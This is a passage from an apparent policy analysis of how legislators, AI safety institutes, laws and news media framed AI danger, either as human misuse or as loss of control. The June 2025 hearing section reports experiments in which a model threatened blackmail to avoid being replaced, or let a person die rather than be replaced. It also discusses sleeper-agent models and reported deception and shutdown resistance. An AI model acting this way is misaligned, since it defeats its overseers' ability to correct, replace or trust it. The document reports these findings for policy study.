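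Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed an agency that could license AI companies and revoke their licences, which could have dealt with both dangers. He compared it to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from a commission. Altman and Marcus agreed, but Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary. The law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker alongside Graham as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing. A nuclear regulator checks whether a reactor is safe even if its operator has good intentions, so licensing AI in the same way would have covered loss of control, although few of the questions had been about it.

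John Kennedy, another Republican, came close to asking about the system itself. He supposed that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, intentionally or not, and asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman's answer included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. These tests were aimed at the system itself, but he proposed them only after a senator asked for rules.

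### Amodei, Bengio and Russell, July 2023

Later in May, hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, and when Blumenthal opened the next hearing in the series, on 25 July, his emphasis had changed. In the second transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he says the word he keeps hearing from the public is "scary". The image of an AI "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" held their attention. He wanted a regulator that would also research countermeasures against, for example, an AI that resists being turned off or one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened.

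Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorted the risks by how soon he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Misuse of systems that were good at science and engineering would come next, and in the long term truly autonomous models might threaten humanity. He spoke mainly about misuse, which he called "an alarming combination of imminence and severity". Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He said existing tools could supply some of the specialist knowledge attackers lack, though incompletely and unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that systems would supply all of it within two to three years.

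Amodei proposed securing the chip supply and the models themselves against "bad actors", requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, and funding research on how to test them. The first proposal treats the danger as a question of who controls AI. The other two could serve that framing or one in which the danger comes from the AI itself. One reason he gave for them was that developers could not easily find all the bad behaviour in a system until they had released it widely, a problem that exists even without bad actors.

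Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, gave equal weight to the severe harm that malicious people could cause intentionally with AI and the severe harm that a system could cause unintentionally by developing strategies that conflict with human values. He asked governments to look at four factors, only the first of which concerns who uses AI: who has access to a system, whether it acts as its makers intended, how capable it is, and how much it can affect in the world. Stuart Russell of Berkeley spoke mostly about human control of AI, his subject for the previous decade. He recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control, and said humanity had responded as if it had sent an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. He wanted a mandatory kill switch for systems that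 break into other computers or copy themselves, and the recall of any product that broke the rules.

The senators then asked about other subjects. Blumenthal first asked about the 2024 election, Klobuchar about faked videos and swindlers who imitate a grandchild's voice, and Blackburn about privacy and musicians' pay. Hawley had said in his opening statement that the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He began his questions with "who controls this technology", meaning the companies that owned it, and raised Google's reported investment of $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%. When Amodei explained how Anthropic trains its models to follow written principles, Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology.

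This fear is about who wields AI, but the wielders are American companies and the remedy would be to limit their power. The race argument calls for almost the opposite, that the same companies move faster. In his second round of questions, Hawley turned to China. He asked how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips and called for the United States to decouple its supply chains from China. A senator could hold both fears without any concern about the AI systems themselves.

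Blumenthal returned to control in his second round of questions. He said superhuman AI made him think of a system that could, "on its own", create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and asked whether people could develop countermeasures. Amodei answered that regulation would be a rubber stamp unless someone could measure the risk first. Bengio estimated that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but said it would not stop people who ignore the rules. He therefore wanted non-profit laboratories in several allied countries to work on defences. His remedy for loss of control also addressed who would hold the technology. He wanted several countries involved so that, if one of their governments stopped being democratic, it would not be the only one with power over a superhuman AI.

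Russell wanted to redesign computers to run only code they can prove is safe, which would help against both bad actors and AI systems that escape human control. He was also the witness least worried about China. He had visited the month before and thought Americans slightly overstated the threat, since Chinese companies were mostly building inferior copies of American systems.

### Leach's study of the series

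In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach analysed all six hearings, which lasted about 15 hours and ended in September 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, then coded the testimony by theme, statement by statement, with each statement usually about three lines of transcript. Leach grouped similar statements and kept memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared. The coding drew on Steven Lukes's account of power as the ability to shape what people think their interests are, and on Langdon Winner's argument that assumptions about progress can hide a technology's politics.

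Leach found that senators took up three ideas put forward by industry witnesses. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman said AI tools might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not, and Leach observes that senators often dropped such qualifications when they repeated the claims. The second was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia, the chipmaker, said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Booker used the same image. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies build technology that carries American values and that restraining them therefore helps China. Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

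AI nationalism overlaps heavily with the race argument, but Leach did not measure the wielder-centric and system-centric framings. The paper gives examples of each understanding but no counts, so it cannot show whether senators spoke more about China than about loss of control. It also assumes that language models copy patterns without understanding anything and that companies exaggerate what the models can do. On that assumption, talk of superhuman AI looks like another form of promotion, and the study has no separate category for testimony such as Russell's.

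The belief that AI development was inevitable affected which controls senators considered. In July 2023, Blumenthal said that AI might be superhuman within a couple of years and that a pause in development wasn't going to happen. Leach concludes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. This seems too strong, since both had supported licensing, and an agency that can refuse a licence can stop a company from releasing a model. But Leach is right that the senators treated a halt as unrealistic and so never examined it as a remedy, although Bengio and Russell had both signed a public letter calling for one.

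Leach's claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is also questionable. The text gives a total of 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, with ten of the 16 from industry. The appendix lists 21. It labels eight simply as technology industry and gives five more, including Bengio and Marcus, a partial or former link to it. Industry therefore supplied well under half of the listed witnesses if only the eight are counted, and about three-fifths if all 13 are.

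Some of those former insiders were the most worried about control. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, among the witnesses at the final hearing. Saunders told the senators that nobody knew how to ensure that artificial general intelligence would be safe and controlled. A witness's industry background therefore does little to predict which danger they would stress.

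### The Senate working group and a British inquiry

While the subcommittee held its hearings, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a separate AI working group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The group held nine closed forums between September and December 2023. Schumer's office set risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" as the subject of the eighth, so control had its own session, which was rare in public hearings. The ninth covered national security.

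The group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. It put innovation first, with a call for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI. A section on safeguards supported testing models according to their capabilities. The senators discussed artificial general intelligence in the section on national security, next to export controls and foreign adversaries. They asked committees to define the term, estimate how likely the technology is and how great its risks would be, and then work out a policy. The roadmap therefore left control as a subject for study, without the funding target and date it gave innovation.

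In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models in February 2024, three months after the government's AI Safety Summit. The peers thought the most immediate security danger was that the models would make existing crimes and attacks easier. They considered it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. They complained that the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow view of AI safety and was neglecting opportunities and nearer harms. At the time, the US senators most interested in loss of control were trying to get their government to act on it. The peers' complaint that their own government had gone too far is fairly good evidence that extreme risks had real influence on British policy. But the "narrow view" they objected to included catastrophic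 misuse as well as loss of control, so the complaint doesn't show which of the two had more influence.

### From oversight to winning the race

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, appeared with him. Fortune (2025) noted that two years earlier Altman had asked for an agency to license and audit AI models, and described the new hearing as all about geopolitics and American dominance. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that all four executives urged a hands-off approach, and that this was a notable shift for some of them.

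The change is easier to interpret than most because the same man spoke both times. In 2023 he proposed a remedy to the Senate that applied to capable models, whoever owned them. By 2025 the remedy under discussion was more American capacity, which makes sense if the main danger is that China gets ahead. But the committee had also changed, from Judiciary, which handles law, to Commerce, which handles industry, and Republicans now ran the Senate. A later section covers what the companies stood to gain.

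### Two races, June 2025

Both framings came up at a House hearing on 25 June 2025. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, began by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the future of AI. "We are in a new Cold War," he said (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of building its model by learning from the outputs of American ones. He had introduced a bill to make advanced chips report their location, so that smugglers could not divert them to China. Moolenaar acknowledged that AI carried "real risk", but every example he gave was something the Chinese government had done or might do.

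Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, had co-founded Gladstone AI, whose 2024 report for the State Department put weaponization and loss of control side by side. He told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was for economic, military and political advantage, which he called the ancient game of great powers "played with new pieces". The second was towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said this race was really "humanity against time", rather than a contest between two countries, because people might lose control of such systems.

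The two races call for different behaviour. The danger in the first is that the other side wins, whereas in the second it is that anybody finishes before they know how to control what they have built, and going faster makes that more likely. Beall did not entirely separate the two. He said that superintelligence would be a crisis if any nation developed it, "particularly a hostile nation", and described the systems as dangerous in the wrong hands and without guardrails.

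Most of his advice concerned the first race. He wanted to stop chip smuggling, citing an estimate that 100,000 chips, worth about $2 billion, had reached China in the previous year. He also called for "deregulation and acceleration" and for AI that would make the armed forces twice as lethal at half the cost. For the second race, he proposed a classified programme to measure both loss of control and weaponization, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. The two sets of proposals are in some tension, since policies that speed up American AI in general are likely to bring superintelligence closer too. Beall partly addressed this later in the hearing, when he said that the gap between the two countries was what mattered, so the United States could adopt federal rules and keep its lead by slowing China down.

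Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also wanted to win, but said that winning was "necessary, but not sufficient" and that safety was needed too. He distinguished misuse of AI from AI systems acting in ways their creators did not intend. As an example of the second, he described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair unless it was allowed to survive. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test, that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world, and that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

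That sentence turned a finding about AI systems in general into an argument about China. Clark's reason was that American companies test for such behaviour and publish the results, while DeepSeek tested mainly for agreement with party doctrine. Publishing the results does not in itself fix the behaviour. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him, and Clark said no, because the companies did this research openly. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months and change later. Clark said that researchers could build such a "sleeper agent" and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

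Of the 14 members who asked questions, four asked about systems that act against people or escape their control. One was Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat. In his opening statement, he showed a film clip, which he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*, of humans fighting a "rogue AI army". Within a few sentences he had turned to China, warning that it was trying to dominate the same kind of technology in order to watch and suppress Americans. He was preparing a bill to require that artificial general intelligence be aligned with human values, and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe.

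Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, combined the two framings more carefully. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether any country, "including our own", might create an independent AI that the world would have to contend with. On this view, a rival is dangerous partly because it may be careless, and beating it would not remove the danger. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

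The last of the four, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said that AI systems in effect write their own rules and would soon do their own research, sometimes in ways that people could not control. Clark answered that nobody would want an AI system to design its successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. Moran also asked for a red line that the Chinese must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AI could build its own successors, a line that an American company could cross just as easily. Moran agreed that it was critical and added that the United States had to win the race.

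The other ten members asked about chips, energy, jobs, propaganda, state laws and how to stay ahead. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Like Beall, he spoke of a race for superintelligence, but he expected the winning country to set the rules for everyone else. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst and the third witness, answered "Absolutely" and worried that Americans would become too preoccupied with what might go wrong. Clark compared safety to the airbags and seat belts that helped sell cars.

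The vocabulary also shifted. When Ashley Hinson, a Republican, said that China would "weaponize" American innovation, Beall thanked her for choosing that word instead of "misuse". Beall had spoken more than any other witness about losing control of machines, but here he encouraged the committee to talk about AI in terms of enemies. When Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether outside checks on high-risk AI should be compulsory, Clark said it was too early because the country first needed tests that everyone trusted. The voluntary tests at the time covered weapons and some kinds of cyberattack, which are mainly questions of misuse.

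The hearing shows that members of Congress were still asking about loss of control in 2025. In some ways their questions were better than before. In 2023, Blumenthal had to imagine a system that resists being turned off. Now Dunn could ask about one that had tried blackmail in an experiment, and Krishnamoorthi asked about another of Anthropic's test scenarios, in which an AI let a person die rather than be replaced. But members now raised loss of control in a debate about China, and most of the practical measures proposed were aimed at China.

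| Hearing | Title | Witnesses | Framing of title | Questions | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Altman, Marcus, Montgomery | Neither | Mostly elections, jobs, copyright and liability | Mixed: licences and tests for capable models; rules for particular uses |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Amodei, Bengio, Russell | Neither | Mostly wielder-centric; some on control | Mixed: secure chips, testing, kill switches, recalls |
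| Senate Commerce Committee, 8 May 2025 | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation | Altman, Intrator, Smith, Su | Wielder-centric | Mostly competition with China | Wielder-centric: light regulation, more American capacity |
| House Select Committee, 25 June 2025 | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | Beall, Clark, Mahnken | Wielder-centric | Mostly wielder-centric; four of 14 members on control | Mixed, mostly wielder-centric: export controls, more energy, testing |

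These four hearings are a selection from a much larger number and don't establish a trend. The two from 2023 come from a single subcommittee whose chairman took a personal interest in AI. The House created the select committee to examine China, so its hearing titles were likely to mention China. A fair test would follow the same committees over several years and count the questions legislators asked rather than the hearing titles.

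Congress mostly chose subjects of the same kind in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on the "AI arms race" in January, another hearing in April covered the theft of American AI, and a Senate hearing in June was about China. But at a roundtable in April, members of Congress said they feared that AI could bring destruction, several months before the events that returned loss of control to the centre of debate.

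## How did safety institutes and safety laws define the danger?

Unlike legislators raising fears in a hearing, a government that founds a testing institute or passes a safety law has to write down which dangers it means. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both renamed them in 2025.

### Four discussions at Bletchley Park

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The plans the UK government published beforehand focused on misuse and loss of control.

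The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises four discussions about risks that delegates held on the first day. François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, chaired the discussion on misuse. His group thought that the latest models, such as GPT-4, made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that this risk would grow. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a discussion of unexpected leaps in capability. His group was particularly worried about open models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

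Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, chaired the discussion of loss of control. Her group thought current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. It expected future models to improve in all three respects. The group said it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control, but that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. It suggested that tighter restrictions on some parts of frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term, but said a pause would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it. The misuse group called for "global and decisive action" but did not mention a pause, although the danger it described had already begun to appear.

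The last group, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, discussed the effects of AI on elections, crime and inequality. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls this subject the most contentious. In a speech in London on the day of the discussions, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that threw an old man off his healthcare plan was "not existential for him". Many civil society organisations were not invited to Bletchley and met at the British Library instead.

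CSIS also noticed that the cybersecurity discussion seemed to cover only non-state attackers, whereas policymakers in Washington worried a good deal about China. Britain had invited China, and an argument between rivals would have disrupted the summit. The discussions of misuse at Bletchley therefore left out the country that American security bodies most often named as the danger. Loss of control is easier to discuss with a rival present, because the rival might lose control of its AI too.

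A week later, a government statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023) said that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". It mentioned wider effects on society separately.

### The founding remits

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a government taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, who stayed on as chair. When the government announced the institute, it said the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" that humanity might lose control of AI completely. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, quoted I. J. Good's remark that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" in the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

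That paper set out four subjects for the institute's first tests:

- abilities that would help malicious people, such as skill in cybercrime, biology or large-scale disinformation
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, damage to privacy and loss of trust in institutions
- the strength of a model's safeguards and the security of its weights
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators, copying itself without help and adapting to people's attempts to intervene

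The paper stated, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It gave the institute no power over releases and said the institute would not certify any system as safe.

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), the government created it to support the department's duties under Biden's Executive Order 14110. Its goals included advancing the science of AI safety and spreading good practice. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 called for its tests to cover both misuse and control, like those of the British institute.

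### Vance in Paris

The third summit, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), the US vice president said he would discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which had been the theme of the first summit. He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it would create jobs. He also promised that AI would never replace human beings, referring to workers.

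The Washington Times (2025) reported the line people remembered from Vance, that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He qualified this, and *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable opinion piece, quotes him as saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". But he mainly contrasted caution with growth, and he did not weigh misuse against loss of control. The danger in his third point, that governments might turn AI into a tool of censorship, is wielder-centric.

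Fortune (2025) reported that neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. Staff of the US AI Safety Institute were not invited to Paris. Axios (2025) reported soon afterwards that the administration also planned to dismiss many of them in its mass firing of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new.

### From safety to security in Britain

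On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed his institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Ten days later he explained it in a written ministerial statement to Parliament, which a colleague repeated in the House of Lords (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. The table compares the statement and the letter with the founding paper.

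| Subject | Remit of November 2023 | Statement and letter of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept, with help from defence scientists |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Kept, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Added, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded, with other parts of the department responsible |
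| Disinformation and persuasion | Included | Not named, but "freedom of speech" excluded |
| Privacy, psychological effects and trust in institutions | Included | Not named |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | Not named |
| Loss of control | Included, with three abilities to test for | Kept as a possible risk "from the models themselves", with no specific tests |
| Origin of models | Open and restricted models | Open and closed models from any country |

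Kyle explicitly removed only one subject from the 2023 list, bias. Fortune reported that the institute had also explicitly given up work on disinformation, but neither text to Parliament uses that word, so Fortune's reading depends on what "freedom of speech" was meant to cover.

In the UK government's press release accompanying the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Hogarth said that "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had always had. These statements don't fit the founding paper, which gave the effects of AI on society, including bias, the same standing as weapons and loss of control. Hogarth may still have been right about what his staff did, since the results that Kyle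 cited in Munich concerned chemistry, biology and the ease of breaking safeguards. If the institute had done little on bias, the renaming mainly removed a stated commitment rather than existing work.

Loss of control remained a concern after the institute was renamed, and Kyle stressed it most in the speech that announced the new name. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He said that losing control of advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and that people had to avoid it "at all costs". Vance had said nothing of the kind in Paris. But Kyle left these sentences out of his statement and letter to Parliament. On this subject, they included only a paragraph citing the International AI Safety Report, which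 warned that risks might come from the models as well as from malicious people. Kyle said that the country must not ignore such risks.

Both documents treat misuse as the default danger, so they are mainly wielder-centric by the second test in the first section. They give examples of misuse and describe a new team and a partnership with the Home Office to address it, but they only warn about loss of control. The institute's research was more balanced. Its first grant fund under the new name covered both the prevention of misuse and "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In July 2025 the institute announced a separate grant programme for alignment research. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and describes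 its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which could cover either framing.

### Three different objections

Critics of the renaming had different complaints. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, was mainly concerned about bias. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, who thought the renamed institute might now focus "exclusively on a far narrower set of concerns". He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle had cited on risks from the models themselves, also documents discrimination by AI systems. He saw no clear plan for dealing with those harms elsewhere. Kyle told Parliament that the department had a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and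 other work on AI assurance.

AI Now was more concerned about the institute's new military partners. Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, said that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that a superficial inspection would give defence systems "a clean chit before they are ready". Khlaaf proposed independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. The institute would have found this hard to provide, since Kyle said its work was rooted in such partnerships.

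Only the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected mainly because the AI systems themselves might be dangerous. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explained that "safety" usually means preventing harm in general, whereas "security" implies an adversary. The group interpreted the new remit as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. It said that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, and that people would soon rely on them in power grids and financial markets.

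The comparison is good, but it was unfair to Kyle, who had said the same day that the institute would study threats to human control. It applied better to what happened in the United States. The group had advised the US government not to waste time arguing about names, as long as the American institute kept working on both misuse and technical risks in the systems themselves.

### The American centre

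The American institute changed its vocabulary before its name. In early March 2025, NIST sent its outside research partners a revised agreement. According to Biometric Update, NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still make sure that commercial systems met "our national security standards".

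The centre remained at NIST and continued to make voluntary agreements with developers and help write voluntary standards. Like the institute, it would also lead unclassified tests for risks to national security. But while Biden's memorandum had listed malicious behaviour by the model itself alongside weapons and cyberattacks, Lutnick asked the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and did not mention loss of control. The words "such as" left staff free to study it, but requiring risks to be "demonstrable" favoured work on misuse, because the most serious loss of control would involve systems that do not exist yet.

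Other lines of the remit were about competition between countries. The centre was to compare American and adversary systems, assess the state of the international AI race and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It would also look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI. This is the only line about systems that secretly act against their users, and it presents a foreign government as responsible. An American model that deceived its own developer would not fit the description, though the test for it might be much the same.

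Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less worried. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description is reasonable for the weapons tests but harder to defend for work on control, which was no longer in the written remit. The office's survival was still significant after the planned firings in February. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, treats the renamings in both countries as signs of securitization. This fits the American remit better than the British one, because Kyle kept a danger that does not come from an enemy.

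In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the American office into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By October, the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order of September 2026, issued on the same day as the White House Accord with AI companies, had told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The new name therefore did not mark a return to fears of superhuman machines.

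That month the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials to report to the White House science director and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can therefore no longer check from its publications whether it studies loss of control.

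### What the laws count as severe

A law's definition of severe risk usually determines which models it covers, what developers must assess and which incidents they must report. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed just before the Bletchley summit, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. In April 2024, four senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, published a framework for federal oversight of extreme AI risks. California's legislature passed SB 1047 that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September after technology companies and investors campaigned against it. A year later he signed a lighter bill, SB 53.

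New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The following month, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Text | Status | Scale of harm | Weapons and attacks | Clause on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | In force October 2023 to January 2025 | "Serious risk" to security, the economy or public health | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
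| Romney framework | Proposal, April 2024 | "Extreme risks" | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | A model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does what would be a serious crime for a person |
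| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Signed December 2025, then amended | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same four kinds of weapon | A model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention" and does what would be a serious crime for a person |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, July 2025 | Large-scale harm, with no figure | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
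| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Expert-level help with the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |

All six texts cover weapons, and only the Romney framework has no clause on control. Two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent who votes with the Democrats published it nine months before Trump returned to office. So senators from both parties already supported an approach to severe risk that focused only on who uses AI while Biden was president.

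The clauses on control cover different cases. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act use the degree of human involvement as the test, so they would cover both a criminal who deliberately releases an agent to act on its own and an agent that behaves in ways nobody intended. SB 53 separates the two, with one clause for crimes a model commits without meaningful oversight and another for a model that evades control. The EU code is the most specific about causes, listing misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking as possible sources of loss of control. A company that signs the code must assess this risk and the other three on its list, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

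SB 53's clause on evading control covers only evasion that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law also excludes harm from the lawful activity of the federal government. Its definition therefore doesn't cover the government using AI to dominate people, one of the oldest wielder-centric fears, as long as the government acts legally.

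Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to SB 53, and they amended it in 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law, SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

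Some laws kept the concern about loss of control, but the US federal government did not. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its clause on evading control, on his first day back in office, three weeks before Vance spoke in Paris. His June 2026 order gives the government an early look at certain new models if their developers agree. As RUSI points out, a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so the public cannot tell whether loss of control is a criterion. California put an explicit clause on loss of control into state law eight months after the revocation. It applies to many of the same companies, several of which have their headquarters in the state. The reverse happened in Britain, where Kyle called loss of control catastrophic but the government has passed no law that defines it.

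The duties attached to these definitions also became lighter in California. SB 1047 would have regulated the model directly by requiring developers to be able to shut it down completely. SB 53 requires them to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents. A developer that publishes a weak plan for keeping control of its model and then follows it has largely complied with the law.

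## Which framing did the news media use?

None of the main content studies sorted news articles by whether the danger came from people or from the AI itself. The closest figures suggest that American and British outlets covered misuse much more than faults in AI systems between 2022 and 2024. Much of the misuse coverage was about fraud, faked video and political manipulation rather than the bioweapons and rival states that worried security officials. Jobs and inequality received about as much coverage as misuse.

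### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The longest study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), covers *The New York Times* from January 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that expressed worry about loss of control was more than three times as high in the study's final years as in the 1980s.

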